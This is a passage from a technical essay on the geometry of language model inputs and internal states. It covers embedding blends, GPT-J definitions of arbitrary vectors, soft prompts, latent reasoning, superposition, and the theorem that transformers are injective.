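Marro and colleagues looked for such answers in six models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3 Medium and Mistral 7B. They used blends of "apples" and "bananas". When the question is whether these things are red, the answer moves smoothly from yes to no, as continuity requires if the answers at the two ends differ. When the question is whether they are a fruit, Llama 3 answers yes along the entire path, which continuity does not require. The blend also works as a noun in "Alice bought some … at the". When told to repeat the word, the models produce only tokens related to apples or bananas, so the blend does not stand for some third word. The models treat blends of "cats" and "dogs" as animals throughout, but their answer to whether these meow depends on the mix.

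Shared properties might survive blending because a model may detect them with dot products. Suppose a model detects fruit by taking the dot product of the input with some direction and checking whether the result exceeds 2. If "apples" scores 3 and "bananas" scores 5, every blend of the two scores between 3 and 5 and so counts as a fruit. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) offers some support for this picture. Moving a word's embedding along the direction of one semantic feature also changed the models' answers about the word's other associations, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two features' directions. We would expect this if the models detected features with dot products.

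The oddest result concerns colour. In Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2, the most common colour of an intermediate blend is green. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models know of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so green may just be a reasonable second choice at both ends. Here is an invented example:

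| Colour | Apples | Halfway | Bananas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Green | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Yellow | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The middle column assumes only that each colour's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, changes linearly along the path. Each colour's probability halfway is then proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. Green is the most probable colour there because it is the only one with a fairly high score at both ends, and this requires no knowledge of an intermediate fruit.

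The appendix has a larger test with 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair. The questions cover a property that both objects have, one that only the first has, one that only the second has, and one that neither has. Marro and colleagues moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. They dropped questions whose two versions had different numbers of tokens, because such versions do not line up token by token.

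| Model | Usable questions | Steepest change | Outside the range of the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34% | 9.0 | 24% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 84% | 5.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 5.4 | 10% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 34% | 9.3 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 7.4 | 23% |
| All | 59% | 6.2 | 21% |

The third column compares the steepest part of the path with a steady change, which would score 1. The average is 6.2, so an answer that kept changing at its top speed would complete the change in about a sixth of the path. The changes are fairly quick but far from a jump, and we couldn't infer this from continuity alone.

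The last column gives the share of questions where the probability of "yes" or "no" goes at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends. Interpolation between scores can explain this, as it can explain green. If "yes" is a fairly good answer at both ends and the competing answers differ between the ends, "yes" will be more probable in the middle than at either end. Marro and colleagues say that simple interpolation cannot explain the result, but that is right only for interpolation between probabilities.

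There is decent evidence that blends of related words keep the properties those words share, at least for the few examples the paper shows in detail, but only weak evidence that the blends acquire new properties.

### Asking GPT-J for definitions

*Mapping the semantic void* used a more open-ended test. It inserted a vector into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and had GPT-J complete the sentence, always taking the most probable next token. It did this for 100 random vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000.

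GPT-J's definition of the centroid itself is "a person who is not a member of a group". At a distance of about 1 from the centroid, where nearly all real tokens lie, most random vectors still produce definitions about people who belong to groups. The definitions are most varied at distances of 5 to 10, where many are of holes, animals, royal families and small round objects. Beyond about 500, most are again about members of groups.

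A follow-up post, *Mapping the semantic void II*, started from ten real words and moved each one along the straight line that runs from the centroid through its embedding. For "broccoli", the definitions were roughly as follows:

| Distance from the centroid | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.51 to 0.53 | A member of the British Royal Family |
| 0.54 to 0.58 | A vegetable in the cabbage family |
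| 1.0 (the token itself) | A vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 6 to 94 | A vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
| 128 to 145 | A small, green, edible vegetable with a pungent smell |
| 145 to 173 | A member of a group with shared attitudes and beliefs |

The vector keeps the word's meaning even when it is a hundred times as far from the centroid as any token. When the vector is moved towards the centroid instead, most of the ten words lose their meaning at about half the token's original distance from it.

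The post also interpolates between pairs of these words in ten steps. From "radio" to "laundry", GPT-J's definition is about broadcasting up to the midpoint, then a place to buy and sell things, then a place to wash clothes. For most pairs, the definition switches from one word's meaning to the other's about halfway, often with a generic definition in between. Definitions that combine both meanings are rare, but between "Laos" and "trumpet" GPT-J describes a trumpet-like instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

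The two findings are consistent. If c is the centroid and a and b are the two tokens' offsets from it, the midpoint is c + ½a + ½b, which contains half of each offset. Half is also roughly where a single word's definition breaks down as the vector approaches the centroid, so at the midpoint both words are close to being lost. "Apples" and "bananas" differ from most of these pairs because their offsets probably have a good deal in common, and the midpoint keeps the common part at full size.

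Distance may also explain why random vectors do so much worse than blends. A random vector at distance 1 from the centroid is nearly perpendicular to every token's offset from the centroid, so it is about 1.41 from every token, which is as far as "broccoli" is from "transistor". An equal blend of two such tokens is only about 0.71 from each.

The sharp borders are consistent with continuity. If GPT-J gives "a device" a probability of 51% and "a person" 49%, a tiny movement can reverse their order, and the rest of the definition depends on its first words. For "transistor", a move from 126.42 to 126.47 changed the definition from a device to a person. Tracking the probabilities, as Marro and colleagues did, would show whether the underlying change is gradual.

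### Are the definitions about the vectors or about the prompt?

A commenter on *Mapping the semantic void* objected that the analysis ignored layer normalisation. Before a layer processes a vector from the residual stream, GPT-J subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which removes nearly all information about the vector's length. Distance from the centroid therefore cannot affect the layers in the way the post's picture of concentric shells suggests.

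Length still has an indirect effect. Because each layer takes a normalised copy as input, the update it adds to the residual stream is about the same size however long the inserted vector is. At a distance of 200, that vector is about 100 times as long as a normal embedding, so the same update changes its direction only about a hundredth as much. Deeper layers then receive almost the raw input instead of the processed vector they were trained to handle. This may be why words lose their definitions somewhere between 100 and 250. Length cannot explain the loss near the centroid, which is about as long as a normal embedding. Definitions are lost there because the vector lacks whatever distinguishes one token from another.

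The post's author replied with a prompt that has nothing between the quotation marks. GPT-J completes it with "A person who is a member of a group", although the prompt contains only ordinary tokens. Generic definitions evidently don't require vectors of unusual length. But this result weakens the original interpretation more than it weakens the objection. It suggests that GPT-J answers this prompt with people in groups by default when it has no usable information about the word, rather than because that meaning is located in a region of the embedding space.

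The post's appendix also shows that definitions near the centroid change with the prompt. At a distance of 0.1 from the centroid, the prompt "According to the dictionary, '…' means" gives "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time. If the prompt names the Oxford English Dictionary instead, 95% of the answers are "'to be' or 'to have'". GPT-J therefore defines vectors from the same small region as a person in one prompt and as a verb in another. Farther from the centroid, the three prompts produce similar themes, such as holes and small round things. But all three ask for a definition, so we don't know whether a vector that GPT-J defines as a hole would also behave like the word "hole" in a story.

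### Soft prompts: vectors that someone has trained

A random vector is unlikely to be useful, but training can find vectors that are. A soft prompt is a short sequence of input vectors trained for a particular task. The developer freezes the model, places the vectors in front of the embedded text, and uses gradients to adjust them to reduce the loss on examples of the task, just as one would train rows of the embedding table. This procedure doesn't require the vectors to stay near any token's embedding.

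Soft prompts often make no sense as text when each vector is replaced by its nearest token. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) notes that different random starts lead to different soft prompts for the same task, and that their nearest tokens seem irrelevant to the task. The paper also proposes that for any text of the right length, some soft prompt has that text as its nearest tokens and works almost as well as the best one. For example, the nearest tokens of a prompt for classifying film reviews could spell out a recipe.

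A vector's nearest token can be far away and only slightly nearer than another token. In the four-token table, the nearest token to (5, 4) is a, at a distance of 5.7, but b is only 5.8 away, so calling the vector "a" tells us very little about it.

In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained an image encoder to supply input vectors to a frozen text-only model, which then wrote meaningful captions. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to speech and measured where the vectors lie. They froze a speech-recognition network and a language model, and trained only a single matrix between them, with a normalisation step on either side of the matrix. Each short slice of audio becomes one input vector for the language model. Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model, transcribes clearly spoken English this way with a word error rate of 3.2%.

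The speech vectors are far from the tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, a token's median cosine similarity with its nearest other token is 0.63. For the speech vectors, the median similarity with the nearest token is between 0.12 and 0.14, and the highest among 12,000 of them is 0.19. If the tokens were evenly scattered, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.09 with its nearest token, so the speech vectors are only slightly closer to the tokens than random directions would be. Their lengths are typical of tokens in the Gemma models, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B they are nearly 13 times the average token's length, and speech recognition still works.

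They also use different directions. Kielian and colleagues ranked the 2,304 perpendicular directions of Gemma 2 2B's input space by how much of the tokens' squared length lies along them:

| Share of squared length | Tokens | Speech vectors | Perfectly even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 64 directions | 28% | 5% to 7% | 3% |
| In the bottom half | 27% | 48% to 49% | 50% |

As noted in the section on training, a table's singular values cannot show whether its thin directions, the ones tokens use little, matter to the model. These figures suggest that they do, since the model can take in speech through vectors that lie largely in those directions. This is not quite proof, because the gradient does not remove parts of a vector that the model ignores, so some of that spread may have no effect on the model.

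A vector can also be near tokens and still be unusable. Kielian and colleagues also tried to carry speech vectors from one language model to another with a linear map fitted to the tokens that the two models share. One version of the map produced vectors as close to the second model's tokens as real tokens are to each other, with median similarities of 0.42 to 0.63, but the transcripts were useless. The usable region described in the first section therefore extends far beyond the neighbourhood of the tokens, and it depends on what the vectors are for.

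### Reasoning without choosing a token

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. To write each token, the model computes probabilities for all tokens, picks one, and uses that token's embedding as the next input. This discards the rest of the distribution. Latent reasoning avoids the loss by feeding a continuous vector back into the model. There are two main ways to do this.

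Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the model's final hidden vector and uses it directly as the next input. Soft Thinking, from 2025, uses a weighted average of the token embeddings instead, with the model's own probabilities as weights:

z = Σ p_i·e_i.

For the four-token table, if the probabilities are 0.7 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.1 for c, the next input is 0.7·(1, 0) + 0.2·(0, 1) + 0.1·(−1, 0) = (0.6, 0.2). In ordinary reasoning, it would have been (1, 0), the row for a.

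Deng and colleagues, who first posted their proposal in October 2025, argue for the weighted average. They show that final hidden vectors and token embeddings have quite different distributions in Llama 3.2 1B, and that the early layers only ever saw the latter in training. They therefore define a latent input as a vector "within the linear span" of the embedding table, and train models to produce a short chain of such vectors in place of the written steps. To isolate the effect of the restriction, they also trained versions that feed back final hidden vectors:

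| Model and test | Written steps | Hidden vectors | Token mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, average of four arithmetic sets | 53.8% | 47.7% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 73.8% | 67.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7% | 7.8% | 19.2% |

The chains are also much shorter, averaging 10 steps instead of 57 on the arithmetic problems. The comparison with written steps on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, is a little unfair because all models had a limit of about 4,000 tokens for their reasoning. The written chains averaged 4,016 tokens, so most of them probably reached the limit. The advantage over hidden vectors does not have this problem and appears in all three rows.

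However, the difference comes from the weights rather than the span. The weights are probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to 1. The mixtures therefore lie in the convex hull of the tokens, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The span of a large embedding table is normally the entire d-dimensional space, so every hidden vector already lies in it. In the four-token example, the convex hull is the square with the tokens at its corners, so the vector (5, 4) is in the span but far outside the hull.

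The convex hull of a full-rank embedding table has all d dimensions, except in the unusual case where all the tokens lie on one hyperplane that misses the origin. The success of Deng and colleagues' method shows that inputs with a familiar scale and average are easier to train with than raw hidden vectors. Since the hull is not a low-dimensional surface, that success does not support the claim they use to motivate the method, that the tokens lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

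Other designs do not build their inputs from token embeddings. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) also feeds back weighted averages, but of 12,000 to 24,000 newly learned vectors instead of the roughly 150,000 token embeddings. This reduces the computation in each step and, according to the paper, also frees the inputs from the meanings of tokens. The speech experiments suggest that a frozen model can use such vectors if training selects them for that purpose.

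### Do models use the whole mixture?

These methods use mixtures in the hope that a model can pursue several lines of reasoning at once. The layers might instead respond to the largest component and ignore the others. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models using Soft Thinking mostly followed the most probable token. They proposed adding randomness to the mixture weights to counteract this.

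In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested the same method. At every 50th step of QwQ-32B's reasoning, they replaced the mixture with the embedding of its most probable token and compared the hidden vectors that the two inputs produced. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B.

Continuity alone might explain these numbers, because one token usually had nearly all the weight in a mixture. The weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the same as two tokens weighted 95.5% and 4.5%. Replacing such a mixture with its main token changes the input only slightly, so it should change the output only slightly. The result shows that Soft Thinking rarely gives a model anything to explore, but it doesn't show what the model would do with an even mixture. When the weights were more even, the candidates were often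 prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket, rather than competing ideas.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the unweighted average of several random token embeddings. In the last layers, the model's predictions became concentrated on a few next tokens. This effect developed gradually during training and did not appear in a copy with random weights. The researchers interpret it as the model committing to a single token. But a confident prediction need not come from any one of the averaged tokens. GPT-J's centroid is the unweighted average of all 50,257 token embeddings, and the model's fluent definition of it matches none of those tokens.

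Their results for Coconut are clearer. They fine-tuned four pretrained models to answer questions about chains of made-up categories ("every dax is a wug"), then removed the latent vectors and measured accuracy again. They also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the task:

| Model | With latent vectors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
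| SmolLM2 360M, fine-tuned | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly need the latent vectors. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted GPT-2's latent vectors into token scores, the final answer was already dominant at the first step, so the model seems to find it directly from the question. In the two-layer models trained from scratch, the vectors give most weight to the correct next category and some to other possible next categories, as they would if the model were exploring several paths. Width also matters. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with 2 layers and 768 columns loses 65 percentage points without its latent vectors, while the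 one with 12 layers and 320 columns loses only 2.

Deng and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models follow several paths. They wrote out alternative solutions to each arithmetic problem and checked which ones the weights of each mixture supported. On average, the support was spread over three or four solutions. The latent vectors probably help the model reach its answers, since the same 1B model averages 55.8% on the arithmetic sets with them and only 24.6% when a rival method trains it to answer with no intermediate steps.

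But different solutions to one problem share many numbers, so a mixture could support several of them even if the model follows only one. The weights also describe only the input to the layers. One could test whether the smaller components affect the answer by replacing each mixture with its largest component, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did for Soft Thinking, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

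## How can the residual stream spread a finite set of points over more dimensions?

In most models, the layers only add to the residual stream, which has the same d entries at every depth. So they don't literally "project" the token embeddings into a higher-dimensional space, as people often say.

What can change is how many of the d directions the vectors spread over, and how many different vectors there are.

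### Models that store short embeddings

A few models do lengthen their vectors at the start. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) described a model that fills in missing words and stores only 128 numbers for each of its 30,000 tokens. A second matrix expands these to the width of the residual stream, 768 in the smallest version and 4,096 in the largest. They argued that an embedding only has to capture what a token contributes in every context, so it needs fewer dimensions than the context-dependent vectors in the layers. The design also saves memory, because at a width of 4,096 a full table would hold about 123 million numbers, while the two smaller matrices hold 4.4 million in total. Meta's OPT-350M widens its embeddings from 512 entries to 1,024, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses the same two-matrix design as *ALBERT*.

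The widened vectors have more entries, but they don't spread over more dimensions. Suppose we widen the four-token table from the first section with a matrix whose rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1):

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| ab | (0, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |

The third entry is always the sum of the first two, so the tokens still lie in a plane. More generally, multiplying a table by a matrix cannot raise the table's rank. If every row is a weighted sum of k vectors, the multiplication turns each row into the same weighted sum of k new vectors. ALBERT's 30,000 widened vectors span at most 128 dimensions, even in the version where each has 4,096 entries.

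### How a non-linear layer moves points off a line

A non-linear map can increase the number of dimensions that a set of points spans, which a matrix cannot do. For example, the map from x to (x, |x|) sends the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which span the plane and do not all lie on one line.

Transformers do this in their feed-forward layers, which process each position's vector separately. A feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a non-linear function to each one. It then multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d entries and adds the result to the residual stream. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports that OPT-66B, a larger model from the same family as OPT-350M, goes from 9,216 entries to 36,864 neurons and back to 9,216 entries.

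Suppose such a layer acts on a residual stream with two entries, and the three points lie on the first axis. Two neurons are enough, one computing x and the other −x, each followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix adds the two neurons' outputs and writes the sum to the second entry.

| Start | Neurons | After ReLU | Update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
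| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Without ReLU, the neurons' outputs would cancel out and the points would stay where they were. Other matrices could move the points, but without a non-linear step the points would always end up on a line.

The second entry was there before the layer used it. The layer's wide middle matters because each additional neuron can bend the set of points in another place. It doesn't supply the extra dimensions, since the 36,864 outputs of OPT-66B's first matrix span at most 9,216 dimensions.

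However, a real embedding table normally spans all d dimensions already, as the section on training explained, so a feed-forward layer cannot increase its rank. The layer can spread the variation more evenly over those dimensions, but it can also concentrate the variation in fewer of them, because ReLU maps every negative number to zero.

Bending also cannot turn a curve into a surface. Applying the layer above to the whole line segment from −1 to 1 gives a V. The V spans the plane, but it is still one-dimensional because a single number locates each point on it. For the states at one position to vary in more than one dimension, the layers need a second input.

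### One token, many states

The second input comes from the other tokens in the text. An attention head takes the vectors at the current position and earlier ones, multiplies each by a matrix, and adds a weighted average of the results to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information between positions, and point out that the choice of positions, which the weights set, is separate from the choice of what information to move, which the matrix sets.

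Suppose, for simplicity, that a head gives equal weight to every position and that its matrix leaves vectors unchanged. If the current token is c, whose embedding is (−1, 0), its state after the head depends on the token before it:

| Tokens | Average | New state of c |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| b, c | (−½, ½) | (−1½, ½) |
| c, c | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| ab, c | (−½, −½) | (−1½, −½) |

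So one token now has four possible states. In GPT-2, a single token of context gives each token up to 50,257 states, and two tokens allow 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, sequences. (Ordinary text produces somewhat fewer. In the example, the tokeniser would never output a followed by b, because it would merge them into ab.)

Attention can also raise the rank without any non-linear step. If the residual stream has four entries and a head copies the previous token's embedding into the last two, the sequence b, c has the state (−1, 0, 0, 1). The table spans only two dimensions, but the 16 possible pairs span four because the two halves of the vector vary independently. Under the support hypothesis, tokens from a curve would give pairs from a surface. That is why Robinson and colleagues' theorem about model outputs, described earlier, multiplies the dimension of the token set by the length of the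 prompt.

Even so, the number of states is always finite. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length sequences. With fixed weights, each of these prompts produces one state at a given position and depth, so a layer cannot have more states at that position than there are prompts. The argument that a finite set has dimension zero therefore applies at every depth, which is how Schulte and Rügamer extend their result beyond the embedding table.

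### Room in the residual stream

Everything that attention and the feed-forward layers add has to share the same d entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it by adding its negative. A head typically reads and writes in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads that use separate subspaces do not interfere with each other. In the four-entry example above, the current token occupies one two-dimensional subspace and the previous token occupies the other.

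The stream's dimensions are then a kind of bandwidth, and the layers can use far more than is available. One feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. Attention heads also use this bandwidth. Each of OPT-66B's 64 layers has 72 heads of 128 dimensions, for a total of 9,216, which is exactly the width of the stream, so the heads of a single layer could fill it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components free up room. For example, some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from, which would erase what they read.

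They suggest that most of the stream is "free" for the layers to use, because in large models the token embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. They give no figure for that fraction, and in Gemma 2 2B, as the previous section reported, more than a quarter of the tokens' squared length lies in the half of the directions that contribute least to it. The free dimensions are therefore probably better described as directions where the tokens vary little than as empty ones.

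### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether the text is in French. If the layers have more features to store than the stream has dimensions, they cannot give every feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. According to the leading account, called superposition, the model instead gives them directions that are nearly perpendicular. Each active feature then slightly disturbs the reading of the others, which is called interference.

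In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress several features into fewer numbers and then recover them. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU. When the network compressed five equally important features into two dimensions, with each feature active in 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

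Two dimensions leave little room, so the interference is large and easy to calculate. Number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon, and let each direction have length 1. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have one of −0.81. If the constant is −0.31, the network reads the features as follows:

| Active features | Dot products with directions 1 to 5 | Readings |
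|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 0, 0.69, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read correctly, though a little weakly, and the network can compensate by using longer vectors. Features 1 and 2 are also read correctly when both are active. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, they look like feature 2, which is inactive. The scheme is still useful because this is rare. When each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs contain more than one active feature.

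Both the rarity of the features and the ReLU are necessary. When the features were always active, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. A network without a ReLU did the same however rare the features were, because it could not remove the interference. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so each active feature interferes far less with the others.

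Superposition lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions, but it does not add dimensions. The pentagon's five features still lie in a plane, and a million features in a 4,096-dimensional model still span at most 4,096 dimensions.

An embedding table can be described in the same terms, with each token as a feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The input is an unusually easy case because exactly one token is active at each position. Confusions like the one between features 1 and 3 can arise only after attention has mixed several tokens.

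It is less certain how far the toy results carry over to language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves say it is "very unclear" what to generalise from them. The geometry can vary even among toy networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks gave some features substantial vectors and others almost none, although all features were equally common. Wide networks gave every feature a substantial vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes from the toy models only that superposition definitely occurs in some situations.

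### Can two prompts reach the same state?

A model has at most as many states as prompts, and it has fewer if different prompts produce the same state. Such collisions are easy to construct by hand. The attention head from the example above averages the same three vectors whether it reads the sequence b, c, a or c, b, a, so the last token has the state (1, ⅓) in both cases.

The collision depends on the weights being exactly equal. If the head instead weights the three positions by 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33, the states are (0.96, 0.30) and (1.03, 0.37). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) considers transformers that start with random weights and train for any finite number of steps. It proves that, with probability one, such a model is injective, meaning that no two different prompts that fit in its context window give the same final-layer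 state at their last token.

The proof begins with a fixed pair of prompts. Let h be the squared distance between their last-token states. Because the prompts are fixed, h depends only on the model's weights. Every component of the transformer is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series gives its exact value near any point, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, the function xy is zero only on the two axes of the plane, and a dart thrown at random has probability zero of landing exactly on either. This rule does not apply to ReLU, which is not analytic and is zero on half of the line.

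The function h is not zero everywhere if at least one choice of weights separates the two prompts. If their last tokens differ, we can switch off all the layers and give those two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, different position vectors will separate them. If the difference comes earlier, one attention head can bring the first differing token to the last position. With random weights, this pair therefore collides with probability zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the probability that any of them collides is also zero.

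The probability of a collision is still zero after each step of gradient descent. A step is an analytic map on the weights, and it is locally reversible except on a set with no volume. It can therefore stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten the region into a set with no volume, such as the set where collisions happen.

### What the theorem assumes, and what it leaves open

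The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vocabulary and context window must be finite, each embedding must have at least four entries, and every layer must have at least one attention head. The non-linear functions must be analytic, and layer normalisation must include a small positive constant so that it never divides by zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. Training must use gradient descent on single examples or batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

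The conditions on the architecture are mild. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use analytic functions in their feed-forward layers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions.

The conditions on training are less realistic. Developers usually train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and they often clip large gradients and store numbers at low precision. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to idealised versions of Adam, but says that clipping and low-precision updates fall outside it. The theorem also assumes that the weights and states are real numbers with unlimited precision. The initial weights must be random, because otherwise two tokens could have exactly the same embedding,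 and swapping one for the other would never change any state.

Even where it applies, the theorem does not determine how many dimensions the states spread over. Projecting any finite set of distinct points onto a random line keeps them distinct with probability one, so all 10^4,814 of GPT-2's full-length prompts could have different states on a single line. Injectivity only means that no two prompts have exactly the same state. Their states can still be too close together for any later layer to separate.

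The states that prompts can reach also leave almost all of the space empty. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) uses an extension of the theorem to study steering, where a researcher adds a chosen vector to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Almost surely, no prompt could have produced the resulting state, because a finite set of points has no volume, so a state moved in an arbitrary direction will nearly always miss it.

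### Looking for collisions in real models

To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons in all. They found no collisions in any layer of any model. The table shows the smallest distance they found between two states:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
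|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the last-layer figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 1.274, the same as Mistral-7B's in this table, so one of the entries may be a mistake. Both values are far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.)

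The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. They also searched more thoroughly around ten prompts whose states were especially close to others. They extended each prompt with every token in the vocabulary and compared the results, about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collisions.

Another of their tests shows how much context one token can carry. They put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", for which the next word is always "dog". Llama-3.1-8B had a different state for the last token after each passage, even though a model could in principle discard the passage and still predict "dog". The smallest distance between any two of these states was 0.046 after the first layer and 6.227 after the last.

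The distances between states grow with depth partly because the layers move the states apart. Llama adds no position vector to its embeddings, so two prompts that end in the same token start with identical vectors at that position, and only the layers can separate them. But the vectors also get longer with depth, which increases the distances without changing the arrangement. Growing distances alone therefore don't show that the layers spread the states over more dimensions.

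von Strauss separated these two effects in Llama 3 and Qwen models. For each layer, he measured how far each prompt's state was from its nearest neighbour, took the value below which the closest 1% fell, and divided it by the average length of the states. The undivided distances grew with depth, but the ratio stayed roughly constant. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the ratio stayed around 0.2 throughout training, so training was not what kept the prompts apart. His measure ignores the very closest pairs, which may separate by more than the change in length. For the rest, most of the growth is a change of scale.

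Because the states differ, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm can recover the text from them, working from left to right. At each position, it tries candidates for the next token until the model, given the tokens already recovered, produces the observed state. Using gradients to choose which candidates to try first, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. However, the algorithm needs the state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but the paper gives no efficient way to recover the text from it.

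*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to a model's output. It reports that the final probabilities also identify the prompt under the same assumptions, including unlimited precision.

That last assumption matters in practice. When von Strauss rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per entry, he still found no collisions. At 4 bits, he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights and left the states at higher precision.

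When prompts are long enough, some must collide, meaning they produce the same final vector, even at ordinary precision, because there are more prompts than possible vectors. GPT-2's final vector has 768 entries. With 16 bits per entry, it can take at most 2^12,288 values, or about 10^3,699, but there are about 10^4,814 full-length prompts, so many of them must share a vector. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and the count doesn't identify which ones collide, so a test on 100,000 ordinary texts would be very unlikely to find a collision. With 32 bits per entry, there are about 10^7,398 possible values, and counting alone no longer proves that any prompts collide.

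## Do measurements show the dimension rising through the layers?

In most transformers, the estimated dimension of the internal states rises over the early layers and falls later. Researchers run thousands of texts through a model and keep one vector per text at each layer, usually the residual stream at the last token. They then estimate the dimension of each layer's set of vectors from the distances between near neighbours. The pattern is well established, but researchers disagree about whether it reflects a real change in dimension.

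### Estimating dimension from ratios of distances

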